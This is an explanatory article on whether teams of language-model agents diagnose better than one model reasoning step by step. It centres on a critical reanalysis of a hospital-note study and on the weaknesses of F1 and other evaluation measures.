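# Do Teams of Language-Model Agents Diagnose Better Than One Model Reasoning Step by Step?

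## The two approaches and how they are scored

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It can suggest a likely diagnosis from a description of a patient. Since about 2024, researchers have also built medical systems in which several "agents", each a language model with its own role, consider the same case, compare arguments and agree on an answer. These systems are usually modeled on the hospital case conference, where doctors from different specialties discuss a patient. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) maps 557 studies of medical systems that plan, use tools or collaborate over several steps, and lists such teams as one of four recurring designs.

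A multi-agent team is a set of model calls with separate roles or tasks whose outputs go into one answer. The language model behind each call is the backbone model, and a team may use the same backbone for every role. Researchers compare the team with a single-agent baseline, which is one language model answering alone. The result depends a good deal on how much work the single model may do and on what counts as a right answer.

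### One patient, four methods

In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman has had a low fever, tiredness and weight loss for three weeks. A dentist pulled one of her teeth two weeks before her symptoms began. Her doctor hears a heart murmur that does not appear in her earlier records, and a urine test shows traces of blood. She has infective endocarditis. Bacteria from her mouth entered her blood and settled on a heart valve, and the infection has begun to affect her kidneys.

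The simplest method is to ask the model for a direct answer. The prompt contains only this description and a request for the diagnosis. It is zero-shot, meaning that it contains no worked examples; a prompt with a few examples is few-shot. The model might reply "glomerulonephritis", an inflammation of the kidney's filters, which would explain the blood in the urine but not the murmur.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this by putting a few problems with step-by step solutions into the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step", then used a second prompt to extract the final answer from the reasoning. With our patient,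 the model might write that the murmur is new, that dental work can release bacteria into the blood, and that an infected valve would explain both the fever and the urine result, before answering "endocarditis". Each step is added to the text the model uses to produce the next one, so the answer can build on intermediate conclusions.

Self-consistency runs the same prompt several times. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one prompt can lead to different lines of reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many such lines and kept the most common final answer, assuming that sound reasoning converges more often than faulty reasoning does. Five samples for our patient might give endocarditis three times, glomerulonephritis once and lymphoma once, so the method would choose endocarditis.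 Each sample is generated independently of the others. Wang and colleagues note that the method needs answers from a fixed set, or some way of telling when two answers agree. For diagnoses in free text, someone has to decide first that "infected heart valve" and "endocarditis" count as the same answer.

In a team, a manager agent might read the case and recruit a cardiologist, a nephrologist (a kidney doctor) and an infectious-disease doctor. Each is a specialist agent, a language model prompted to reason as that kind of doctor would. Working separately, the cardiologist and the infectious-disease agent answer endocarditis, and the nephrologist answers glomerulonephritis. In a debate round, the agents then read each other's arguments and may change their answers. The nephrologist agent receives the points about the murmur and the tooth, writes that endocarditis can itself inflame the kidneys,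 and switches. The manager records endocarditis as the final decision. *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (Lee, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses a team built on roughly this plan to find conditions in hospital notes. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the debate method, using copies of one model with no specialties. Each copy read the others' answers and wrote a new one.

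### Why a team might help, and why it might not

When one model reasons step by step, nothing else checks its reasoning. If its second sentence wrongly blames the kidneys, the remaining sentences may only elaborate the mistake. Du and colleagues designed debate as a remedy, in which agents work separately and their disagreements are meant to make each re-examine its own reasoning. Assigning roles is meant to help the team overlook less, since a model prompted as a cardiologist should focus on the murmur and one prompted as a nephrologist on the urine test. A team can also divide the labour. Our patient's story fits in a paragraph, but a real record may run to hundreds of pages, and an agent that reads only the laboratory results has less to keep track of.

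However, the specialists are often the same model given different role prompts. A prompt that begins "you are a nephrologist" adds no nephrology to what the model learned in training, and a gap in its knowledge will probably show up in every agent. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three human doctors with different educations. According to Fan and colleagues, a team's value depends on whether its communication yields additional evidence or merely repeats the same model's output.

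*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing teams with single models, gives a mathematical version of this worry. It proves that if every agent reads the same text, nothing the agents write to one another can add information about the correct answer beyond what the text already contains. However, the theorem concerns an ideal reader. A real model does not extract everything on a first pass, and may do better with more computation, such as debate. The theorem therefore leaves open whether debate must lose to a single model with the same resources, and only experiments can settle that question.

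Agents can also lose information when they pass messages. If C is everything a single model has in view, M is the messages agents pass on, and Y is the right diagnosis, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), because the agents produce M from C. This basic inequality of information theory means that the messages carry at most as much information about the diagnosis as the full record does. If the nephrologist agent summarises the case and leaves out the tooth, an agent that sees only the summary cannot recover that detail. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this argument to explain why one model should do at least as well as a team, provided it makes full use of what it has read. They add that a team that filters and organises the material may do better when the record is so long or cluttered that a single model uses it badly.

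Agents in a debate can also conform to their peers. Du and colleagues observed that their agents were rather "agreeable", and suspected that training models to please human raters was part of the reason. An agreeable agent will give up right answers under pressure as well as wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of this trade-off. Suppose that a debate round corrects a wrong agent 30% of the time and talks a right agent out of its answer 10% of the time. If agents start out right in 60 cases of 100, the round repairs 12 answers and spoils 6. If they start out right in 90, it repairs 3 and spoils 9. The round breaks even when the share of agents that start out right equals the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates, here 75%. The model assumes that the rates stay fixed however many peers are right, which is surely too simple, but it shows how a procedure that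 improves a weak backbone model could make a strong one less accurate.

### Four tasks that share a name

Researchers use "clinical reasoning" for tasks that have little in common. In an exam question, the model reads a tidy paragraph about the patient and chooses from a handful of diagnoses. In detection from notes, it uses what the patient reported and what the staff measured to answer yes or no to whether she has a particular disease, such as endocarditis. In open diagnosis from a case report, it reads the whole case, including test results, and names the disease in its own words, sometimes as a ranked list.

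A step-by-step work-up is the least like an exam. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argue that ready-made vignettes risk overstating what models can do, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts. In their test, the model starts with two or three sentences about the case and must ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A second model has the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. For our patient, the opening might mention only fever and tiredness. The model would learn about the tooth only if it asked about recent dental work, and about the bacteria only if it ordered blood cultures. Tests cost money, so the researchers score spending as well as correctness.

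The distinction matters especially for teams. In an exam question, a note or a full case report, every agent can read the same fixed text, so the theorem about adding no information applies. In a work-up, the information available depends on which tests are ordered. An agent assigned only to challenge the leading diagnosis might prompt a test that a single model would have skipped, and the result would be new information. A gain on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of a gain on another.

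None of these tasks tests models in actual medical practice. Fan and colleagues rank evaluations on five levels, from lowest to highest: fixed benchmarks, simulated environments, old clinical records, external testing by other experts or institutions, and prospective studies in working clinics. Exam questions are on the first level and simulated work-ups are on the second.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

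Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It suits exam questions, but it can mislead when a condition is uncommon. Suppose a system reads 200 hospital notes, 40 of them from patients with endocarditis, and answers yes or no to each.

| | Has endocarditis | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers yes | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 50 |
| System answers no | 10 (false negatives) | 140 (true negatives) | 150 |
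| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The system is right in 170 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 0.85. A program that always answered "no" would score 0.80 but miss every patient with the disease. Precision and recall distinguish the two. Precision is the share of positive answers that are right, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. When it is low, many positive answers are false alarms, which lead to needless tests and worry. Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds rather than misses, here 30 of 40, or 0.75.

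F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table this gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A system with perfect precision that finds only one patient in ten gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. The formula leaves out true negatives, so the program that always answers "no" scores zero. But F1 gives false alarms and missed patients equal weight, which few doctors would accept for a dangerous infection.

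Many studies test several medical conditions and report a macro-average, which is the simple average of the scores for each condition. If the F1 is 0.67 for endocarditis, 0.80 for heart failure and 0.45 for sepsis, the macro-average is 0.64. A condition with 15 patients counts as much as one with 150, so a few changed answers in the smaller group can shift the overall average.

### When a model marks the answers

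Yes-or-no answers are easy to score, but free-text diagnoses are harder because the same disease can have several names. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency-department diagnoses, gives the example of "CAD" and "coronary artery disease". A program that compares letters would mark these as different. Many studies therefore use a model judge, a language model that decides whether a free-text diagnosis matches the correct one. When a patient has several diagnoses, the judge can count the matches. If the record lists four diagnoses and the system proposes five, of which three match, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4.

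Nori and colleagues gave their judge a five-point scale, written by physicians, for scoring how closely an answer matches the correct diagnosis, and counted four points or more as correct. An answer earns four points if it names the core disease and misses only a secondary detail, so that treatment would stay largely the same. An answer in the right general category but with a major error about cause or site earns three and is marked incorrect. Moving the threshold by one point would change every accuracy figure in such a study.

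Model judges are imperfect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement rates with human experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies. In one of these, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion it scores. Tran and Kiela reason that a judge that applies one fixed rubric to both systems cannot cause a difference between them, but this is true only if the judge errs equally often on both. Teams may write longer and more detailed diagnoses than single models, and a judge that overrates detail would favour them.

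### Giving the single model the same budget

Three specialists who answer, debate once and hand over to a manager for the decision require at least seven model calls. A direct answer requires one. If the team wins, the discussion may deserve the credit, or the six extra calls may. An equal-compute comparison separates these explanations by letting the single model use as many tokens or samples as the team. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.)

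Counting calls understates how many tokens a debate uses, because the agents also read each other's answers. If the patient's description takes 600 tokens and an answer takes 400, one sample uses 1,000 tokens and three independent answers use 3,000. In the debate round, each agent rereads the case, reads its two peers' answers and writes a new one, which takes 1,800 tokens per agent and 5,400 for all three. The total is 8,400 tokens without counting the manager, so a fair comparison would be with a vote over about eight samples from one model.

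Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that budgets need not match exactly. A team's higher score can be credited to collaboration only if the baseline used at least as much computation as the team. A baseline that used no more than the team and scored as well is enough to reject the claimed gain. If a direct answer is right in 70% of cases, a team in 80%, and a vote among one model's answers with the team's budget in 78%, then extra computation accounts for eight points of the team's ten-point gain over the direct answer. Collaboration accounts for at most two, because one model might have matched the team by using the same budget better.

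Which resource to equalise is open to dispute. Tran and Kiela count only the tokens that models use for reasoning, not those in prompts or final answers. This favours teams, because the messages that agents read from one another are not counted. Other studies might match total tokens, money, waiting time or the number of tests ordered, and a team can be ahead on one measure and behind on another.

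### Models that reason without being told to

In 2022, telling a model to think step by step changed what it did. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which reason at length before answering without being told to, so these models mostly don't need the instruction. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, an undated guide from the period of its o3 and o4-mini models, advises developers to avoid chain-of-thought prompts, which it calls unnecessary and sometimes a hindrance. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accepted requests with reasoning switched off.

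This makes the baselines harder to interpret. Ariel and colleagues also found that many ordinary models write out their working even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so a "direct answer" in a published table may include a chain of thought. To prevent this, an evaluator has to write the start of the reply and cut the model off a few words later. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, warn that the older kind of chain-of-thought prompt, with its human-written examples, can hold back a model that already reasons well in its own style. A new method that beats such a baseline may do so because the prompt held the model back.

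In 2024, a team of agents could outperform a single model instructed to reason step by step on diagnosis. In 2026, the comparison is with a single model that may weigh findings such as a murmur and a urine test against each other, doubt its first idea and revise it, all within one call. The team can use the same reasoning model, but then each specialist has already done much of this alone before the discussion begins. The earlier experiments did not test whether discussion still adds anything under these conditions, so a result is hard to interpret without the model's name and the date.

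## Five specialist agents reading hospital notes

In August 2025, Lee and colleagues published a test of a team much like the one in the endocarditis example, with a manager that recruits specialists. They compared how well the team and a single agent using zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting found medical problems in hospital notes. Both used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta (2024) had released sixteen months earlier. The model was already old by the time of the study, since Meta had moved on to Llama 4 and other developers were selling reasoning models, which Llama 3 is not. But the researchers could run it on their own server, so they didn't have to send patient records to an outside company.

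### Where the notes and the answers came from

The notes come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a single large hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The database includes vital signs, medications, laboratory results and staff notes (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* reports that the records cover more than 38,000 patients between 2001 and 2012.

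Medical students learn to write a daily progress note in a four-part format called SOAP. The subjective part holds the patient's history and what she reports. The objective part holds the examination, vital signs, test results and medications. The assessment gives the doctor's view of what seems to be wrong, and the plan lists each problem with a treatment. For our endocarditis patient, the fever and the pulled tooth would be in the subjective part, and the murmur and the urine test in the objective part. The word "endocarditis" might not appear until the assessment.

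In *Hierarchical Annotation for Building A Suite of Clinical Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Gao, Dligach and colleagues (2022) had two trained medical students label 768 of these notes line by line and mark every problem the treating doctor had named in the plan. Lee and colleagues used these problems as the answer key.

They gave the agents only the subjective and objective parts. With the assessment or plan included, they write, "the task could become a simple keyword search". For the same reason, they listed 14 diagnoses that take some inference, leaving out simple symptoms, and kept a note only if at least one of the 14 was in the answer key but did not appear in the subjective or objective text. This left 420 notes.

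The experiments covered the three most frequent of the 14 diagnoses. In congestive heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Each method answered a separate yes-or-no question about each condition for every note, which makes 1,260 answers in all.

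The filter removed the names of the diagnoses but not every hint of them. Gao and colleagues count the medication list as objective data, so the agents could see what the doctors had already prescribed. A prescription for furosemide, a drug that drains excess fluid, may mean that the doctor suspects heart failure. In the transcripts that Lee and colleagues print, the single agent cites furosemide as evidence in one case and two strong antibiotics in another. Both times it reached a diagnosis not in the answer key.

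The answer key has its own weaknesses. It records what one doctor wrote on one day, and no panel of experts reviewed the cases afterwards. Gao, Caskey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tasks 1 and 3 from Progress Note Understanding Suite of Tasks* that the published problem lists also omit any problem the students judged unrelated to the rest of the note, because a reader could not have inferred it. When both students labelled the same ten notes, they disagreed on about 18% of the labels, and more than half of the disagreements were about whether a problem was indirectly related to the main diagnosis or not related at all. If Lee and colleagues used the lists as published, a few patients whose doctors wrote "sepsis" may be counted as not having it.

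### From first opinions to a final answer

The team takes one question about one note at a time. The manager agent reads both and names five relevant specialties. In response to another prompt, it lists the areas of expertise for each specialty, and these go into the specialists' instructions. The specialist it recruited most often was a nephrologist for kidney questions, a cardiologist for heart failure, and an infectious-disease specialist for sepsis. Its choices varied a good deal from note to note, and over the whole experiment it created 47 different roles for the sepsis question alone.

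In round 1, each of the five specialists reads the text separately, writes out its reasoning, and answers yes or no. If at least 80% of them (four of the five) agree, the manager records their answer and the case ends, so only a 3–2 split leads to a debate.

In round 2, each specialist receives the answers and reasoning of the other four and may change its vote. The manager counts the votes again, and if the team is still split, there is a third round that works the same way. If the specialists still disagree, the manager dismisses them, summarises their arguments and recruits five new specialists, who start from round 1. The manager can replace the team twice. If the third team also fails to agree, the manager reads the record of all the debates and decides by itself.

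An easy question therefore takes at least seven model calls, two to recruit the team and five to answer. The hardest question would take 45 specialist answers plus the manager's own work. The single agent reasons once and answers once. Lee and colleagues did not run an equal-compute comparison, such as a vote among five answers from the single agent's prompt.

Lee and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to 0.5. At this setting an agent can answer the same question differently each time, so they ran the whole experiment twice. Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so they also had their software summarise the longest message whenever a conversation filled 70% of the model's context limit. This probably happened rarely in round 1, because the subjective and objective parts of a note add up to roughly 900 tokens, based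 on the average section lengths that Gao and colleagues give. Each specialist could easily read all of it, and the team had no long record to divide among its members.

### The first run

The table gives the results for the single agent and for what Lee and colleagues call the dynamic team, whose specialists are chosen separately for each note.

| Condition | Method | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
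|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Single agent | 26 | 49 | 66 | 279 | 0.347 | 0.283 | 0.311 |
| Heart failure | Dynamic team | 26 | 42 | 66 | 286 | 0.382 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| Acute kidney injury | Single agent | 80 | 86 | 54 | 200 | 0.482 | 0.597 | 0.533 |
| Acute kidney injury | Dynamic team | 83 | 89 | 51 | 197 | 0.483 | 0.619 | 0.542 |
| Sepsis | Single agent | 96 | 78 | 33 | 213 | 0.552 | 0.744 | 0.634 |
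| Sepsis | Dynamic team | 99 | 82 | 30 | 209 | 0.547 | 0.767 | 0.639 |
| Macro-average | Single agent | | | | | 0.460 | 0.541 | 0.493 |
| Macro-average | Dynamic team | | | | | 0.471 | 0.556 | 0.502 |

The macro-averaged F1 rose from 0.493 with the single agent to 0.502 with the team. The team found 208 of the 355 true cases and the single agent found 202, and each raised 213 false alarms. In heart failure, the team found no more patients than the single agent but raised seven fewer false alarms. In kidney injury and sepsis, it found three more patients each but raised three and four more false alarms, respectively. Lee and colleagues call the trade-off in sepsis highly desirable, because missing a sick patient usually does more harm than a false alarm, but their claim rests on only three additional patients.

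Both methods did badly in absolute terms. The team got 900 of 1,260 answers right and the single agent got 894, but a program that always answered "no" would have got 905. That program's F1 score would be 0, but on heart failure, a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.36, higher than either method. Both methods missed 66 of the 92 patients with heart failure.

Part of the reason is surely that the filter removed the easy notes. Heart failure may also be especially hard to see in one day's findings, because it is often a long-standing condition that treatment keeps under control. In any case, neither method was close to being useful on a ward.

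### Teams with fewer specialists, or none

Lee and colleagues also tried three other kinds of team, all with five agents. The generic team had no specialties at all. The static-dynamic team had two fixed specialists for each condition, with the manager choosing the rest. For kidney injury, for example, the fixed members were a nephrologist and an intensive-care specialist. (The researchers had asked another model, GPT-4.5, which specialties were most relevant.) The hybrid team mixed two agents without roles, two fixed specialists and one chosen by the manager. These are the macro-averaged F1 scores in both runs:

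| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.493 | 0.472 |
| Dynamic team | 0.502 | 0.484 |
| Generic team | 0.480 | 0.486 |
| Hybrid team | 0.487 | 0.486 |
| Static-dynamic team | 0.477 | 0.482 |

In the first run, only the dynamic team beat the single agent. In the second, all four teams did, and the generic and hybrid teams scored slightly higher than the dynamic one. Much of the difference between runs came from the single agent, whose score fell by 0.021 by chance alone. That drop is larger than the dynamic team's lead over the single agent in either run, which is a reason to doubt that the lead is real.

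The generic team is the most informative of the three because it lacks the specialist roles but is otherwise the same. If the roles improved diagnosis, the dynamic team should beat the generic team consistently. It did on kidney injury, by 0.542 to 0.503 in the first run and 0.512 to 0.498 in the second. On heart failure the generic team was ahead both times, though by only 0.002 in the first run, and on sepsis each team won once. Perhaps a role prompt helps with kidney injury because the diagnosis depends on numerical thresholds and a nephrologist's instructions prompt the model to use them, but two runs are too few to establish that.

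The static-dynamic team's result is puzzling. On kidney questions, the manager would usually have recruited the team's fixed nephrologist anyway, so the static-dynamic and dynamic teams must often have been much alike. Yet their scores differed by 0.025 in the first run, almost three times the dynamic team's lead over the single agent.

Lee and colleagues made the dynamic team their main configuration because it was the only one to beat the single agent in both runs. They say the other trials helped lead them to this design, but all the trials used the same 420 notes as the headline result. When researchers pick the best of four teams on the same notes they use to report its score, that score tends to be slightly too high. The second run doesn't remove this problem, because it redid the random word choices but used the same patients. Lee and colleagues also argue that the dynamic team is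 convenient, since a manager that picks its own specialists needs no adjustment for a new disease. This is an advantage over fixed roles, but not over a team without roles, which needs no adjustment either.

### How often the agents debated

The protocol makes room for long arguments, but few seem to have taken place. Lee and colleagues report the average number of rounds before a final decision:

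| Condition | Rounds when the answer was right | Rounds when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Acute kidney injury | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Sepsis | 1.15 | 1.21 |

The average number of teams per question was between 1.01 and 1.05, so the manager hardly ever had to recruit a new one.

Most cases apparently ended without any debate. In round 1, each agent analyzes the case without reading the others' answers, and every question that goes further adds at least one round to the total. An average of 1.06 rounds for heart failure questions therefore means that at most 6% of them reached a debate. The highest average, for sepsis questions that the team got wrong, means that at most 21% of those did.

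The paper is somewhat unclear about this. Lee and colleagues call the rounds they count "debate rounds", and they write in one place that teams often agreed after a single round of exchanging views, which would mean that the agents had read each other's answers at least once. Elsewhere they write that most cases ended in the first round.

The figures on changed votes imply that most of the 420 heart failure questions did not go to debate. A debate starts only from a 3–2 split, so a team can reach four votes only if an agent switches. If the agents had debated every question, there should have been around 400 switches or more. Lee and colleagues list five specialties that together filled about 85% of the places on the heart failure teams, and agents in these specialties switched to the winning side 67 times. However, that is still a lot of switches for the roughly 25 debates that an average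 of 1.06 rounds would allow, so the researchers may have counted rounds in a way that their description of the protocol does not make clear.

If most cases did end in round 1, the experiment mainly compared one chain of thought with a vote among five agents. The generic team's members all had the same instructions, so their vote was nearly the same as self-consistency with five samples.

### Two arguments about kidneys

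Lee and colleagues read the transcripts for a random sample of the questions on which the team and the single agent disagreed, to see what effect discussion had when it happened. They print excerpts from six of the transcripts, three in which the team was right and three in which it was wrong.

In one of the successes, a patient's creatinine had risen from 1.3 to 1.4 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The patient had also passed only 430 mL of urine in 24 hours. The single agent noted that 1.4 was high and answered that the patient had acute kidney injury. The team's nephrologist agent at first said the same, citing both the creatinine and the urine. But the internal-medicine agent pointed out that the diagnosis requires a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL or 50%, and this rise was only 0.1. In round 2 the nephrologist agent agreed and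 changed its vote to "no", which was also the team's final answer and matched the answer key.

This is how debate is supposed to work, but the internal-medicine agent cited an incomplete rule. *Acute Kidney Injury Network* (Mehta, Kellum and colleagues, 2007) gives three criteria, any one of which is enough. Two are the creatinine thresholds, and the third is urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for more than six hours. If the patient's 430 mL of urine was the total for 24 hours, the average was about 18 mL an hour, which is below the limit for anyone who weighs more than 36 kg, and therefore for almost any adult.

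A 2012 guideline keeps the urine criterion, and *Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism*, a study of intensive-care patients, describes that guideline as still official. So the nephrologist agent may have been right the first time.

The treating doctor may still have had good reasons not to list kidney injury. Mehta and colleagues note that diuretics and hydration affect urine output, and a minority of their experts thought the criterion was not specific enough. Some doctors in the database could not have used this definition, because they wrote their notes before 2007. The transcript shows that an agent changed its answer for a stated reason, but it is harder to say whether the new answer was closer to the truth about the patient.

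In the other kidney transcript, the team's answer was wrong according to the answer key. The patient's creatinine was falling, from 1.3 to 1.0 mg/dL, and the single agent saw no sign of acute kidney injury. The cardiologist agent in the team also answered "no" in round 1 and gave the correct creatinine thresholds. The nephrologist, critical-care and urologist agents all cited the patient's low urine output and creatinine that they considered high. In round 2 the cardiologist agent changed its answer, writing that it was "revising my initial response to align with the majority opinion", and the team answered "yes".

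Lee and colleagues call this groupthink. The term fairly describes the behavior of the cardiologist agent, which had the creatinine argument right and dropped it. But the majority had a better case than the answer key suggests, because the patient had passed 310 mL of urine in 24 hours, even less than in the first case. The two patients had similar findings, but the team reached opposite conclusions depending on whether its members were discussing creatinine or urine.

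A heart failure transcript shows a plainer case of an agent deferring to another. The nephrologist agent first answered "no", and had good grounds, since the pressure in the patient's neck veins was not raised and the heart sounded normal. After reading the cardiologist agent's argument, it wrote that its focus was on the kidneys and fluid balance, and switched to "yes". The answer key listed "no". Both agents were the same Llama model, so the cardiologist agent had no extra knowledge of hearts. The role prompts seem to have given the nephrologist agent a reason to defer.

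The correct answer was "no" in all six printed cases, so the transcripts only show agents persuading each other to drop false alarms or to accept them. None shows a team finding a sick patient whom the single agent had missed, although Lee and colleagues present this as the team's main advantage.

Lee and colleagues also tried to measure which specialists had the most influence. Their "decisiveness score" is the number of times a specialist changed its vote to what became the final answer, divided by the number of times it appeared. An agent therefore earns no credit for changing other agents' votes. In the first kidney case, the internal-medicine agent supplied the argument, but the nephrologist agent would get the credit. The emergency physician agent scored highest, with 17 changes in 113 appearances on kidney questions, or 0.150, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of its critical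 role in swaying the team. They suggest that such scores could one day decide how much each agent's vote counts, but this might give extra weight to the agents that are easiest to persuade.

### The authors' conclusion and the limits they state

Lee and colleagues conclude that their results confirm their initial hypothesis that a team with specialists chosen for each case outperforms a single model. They emphasize the team's recall, which was higher on average in both runs but not for every condition. In the second run, the team's recall for heart failure was 0.261 against 0.293 for the single agent, which means it found 24 patients instead of 27.

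Lee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The notes are all of one type and come from one database, and the experiments covered only three of the 14 diagnoses. The backbone model can invent facts, and groupthink may lead a team to adopt an error instead of catching it. Teams also cost more to run than a single agent, and the researchers lacked the computing power to work out the best number of agents or rounds. Most importantly, no clinicians had checked the outputs or judged whether the agents' reasoning was medically sound. The researchers describe the system as a research prototype, not a diagnostic tool. The version in the proceedings of a computing conference in October 2025 is a one-page abstract.

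For future work, they propose adding an agent whose only job is to challenge the emerging consensus, giving more weight to each specialist's view before it read the others', or running the specialists on different backbone models. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) has since tested the last idea with newer models on other diagnostic tasks, and found that mixed teams did better than teams built on one company's model.

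## What a gain of 0.01 in F1 means

In the hospital-note study, the team of agents scored higher than the single agent in macro-averaged F1, by 0.009 in the first run and 0.012 in the second. Some other teams of medical agents have shown larger gains, but this study is a good worked example because Lee and colleagues reported the number of patients behind each score. Readers can use those counts to work out how many answers changed, whether chance could explain the change, and whether a doctor would want it.

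### Six more right answers

In the first run, the team led by 900 right answers to 894, or about half a percentage point of accuracy. The team got seven more right on heart failure, the same number on kidney injury and one fewer on sepsis, yet its F1 was higher for all three conditions.

Lee and colleagues give only rates for the second run, but the counts follow from these because the number of patients with each condition did not change. The table shows the team's lead over the single agent, with negative numbers where the team was behind.

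| Condition | Right answers, run 1 | F1, run 1 | Right answers, run 2 | F1, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +7 | +0.014 | +12 | −0.002 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0 | +0.009 | −5 | +0.005 |
| Sepsis | −1 | +0.005 | +9 | +0.033 |
| All three | +6 | +0.009 | +16 | +0.012 |

In three of the six comparisons, accuracy and F1 moved in opposite directions. This happens because the two measures weigh mistakes differently. Written with counts instead of precision and recall, the formula for F1 is

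F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For sepsis in the first run, the single agent scored 192/303, or 0.634. The team found three more patients, which adds 6 to the top of the fraction and 3 to the bottom. It also raised four more false alarms, which adds 4 to the bottom. The result is 198/310, or 0.639. Accuracy counts the same changes as three answers gained and four lost.

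If a system's F1 is F, finding one more patient offsets 2/F − 1 extra false alarms. At the single agent's score on sepsis, that is about 2.2 false alarms per patient, so the team could have raised six more false alarms and still improved its F1. On heart failure, where the single agent scored only 0.311, the rate is 5.4. The lower a system's F1, the more false alarms it can raise for each extra patient it finds without lowering its score. Nobody chose these rates on medical grounds.

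This is one reason why statisticians dislike F1 for medical use. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 measures by two criteria in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. A measure should give its best expected score to a model that states the correct probabilities. It should also either measure only statistical quality or properly weigh errors by the harm they do. F1 was the only measure that met neither criterion.

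*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) also shows that F1 depends on how common a condition is, even when the system detects sick patients and clears healthy ones at the same rates. A macro-average therefore combines scores on slightly different scales, and *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) lists poor averaging across classes and runs among the measure's flaws. In the first run, about half of the team's macro-averaged gain came from heart failure, where the only change was seven fewer false alarms.

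### A program that always answers "yes"

The program from the previous section that answers "yes" to every heart failure question finds all 92 patients with the condition and raises 328 false alarms. Its F1 is 184/512, or 0.359, which is higher than either method's.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a system cannot tell patients apart at all, each additional "yes" raises its expected F1, so answering "yes" every time maximizes it. The resulting score depends only on how common the condition is. For the three conditions in this study it would be 0.359, 0.484 and 0.470, a macro-average of 0.438. An F1 of 0.49 should therefore be compared with 0.44 rather than zero.

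The program also shows how easily F1 can rise by this much. If the single agent's first-run answers on kidney injury and sepsis were kept, but its heart failure answer were changed to "yes" for every patient, its macro-averaged F1 would rise from 0.493 to 0.509, above the team's 0.502.

The two methods may still have drawn useful information from the notes. The single agent answered "yes" for 28% of the patients who had heart failure and 15% of those who did not. Its F1 is low mainly because it said "yes" too rarely. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing model judges, recommends avoiding this problem by averaging recall with specificity, which is the share of patients without the condition whom the system correctly clears. A program that gives everyone the same answer always gets 0.5 on this measure. On heart failure, the single agent gets 0.567 and the team 0.577. Averaged over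 the three conditions, they get 0.651 and 0.658, so the team is still ahead by 0.007.

### The same baseline, run twice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise in such scores. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the researchers tested on one set of questions when others would have served equally well. The variances from the two sources add up to the total variance.

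Rerunning an experiment on the same notes shows only the prediction noise, which was considerable in this study. Between the first run and the second, the single agent's F1 fell by 0.021 and its right answers fell from 894 to 876. The team's F1 fell by 0.018, with eight fewer right answers. The team's second score, 0.484, was below the single agent's first. If Lee and colleagues had run each method only once and happened to get those two results, they would have reported that the team scored 0.009 lower than the single agent.

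Two runs are too few to measure this noise well. Wang recommends estimating it from individual answers rather than from each run's total score. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual answers.

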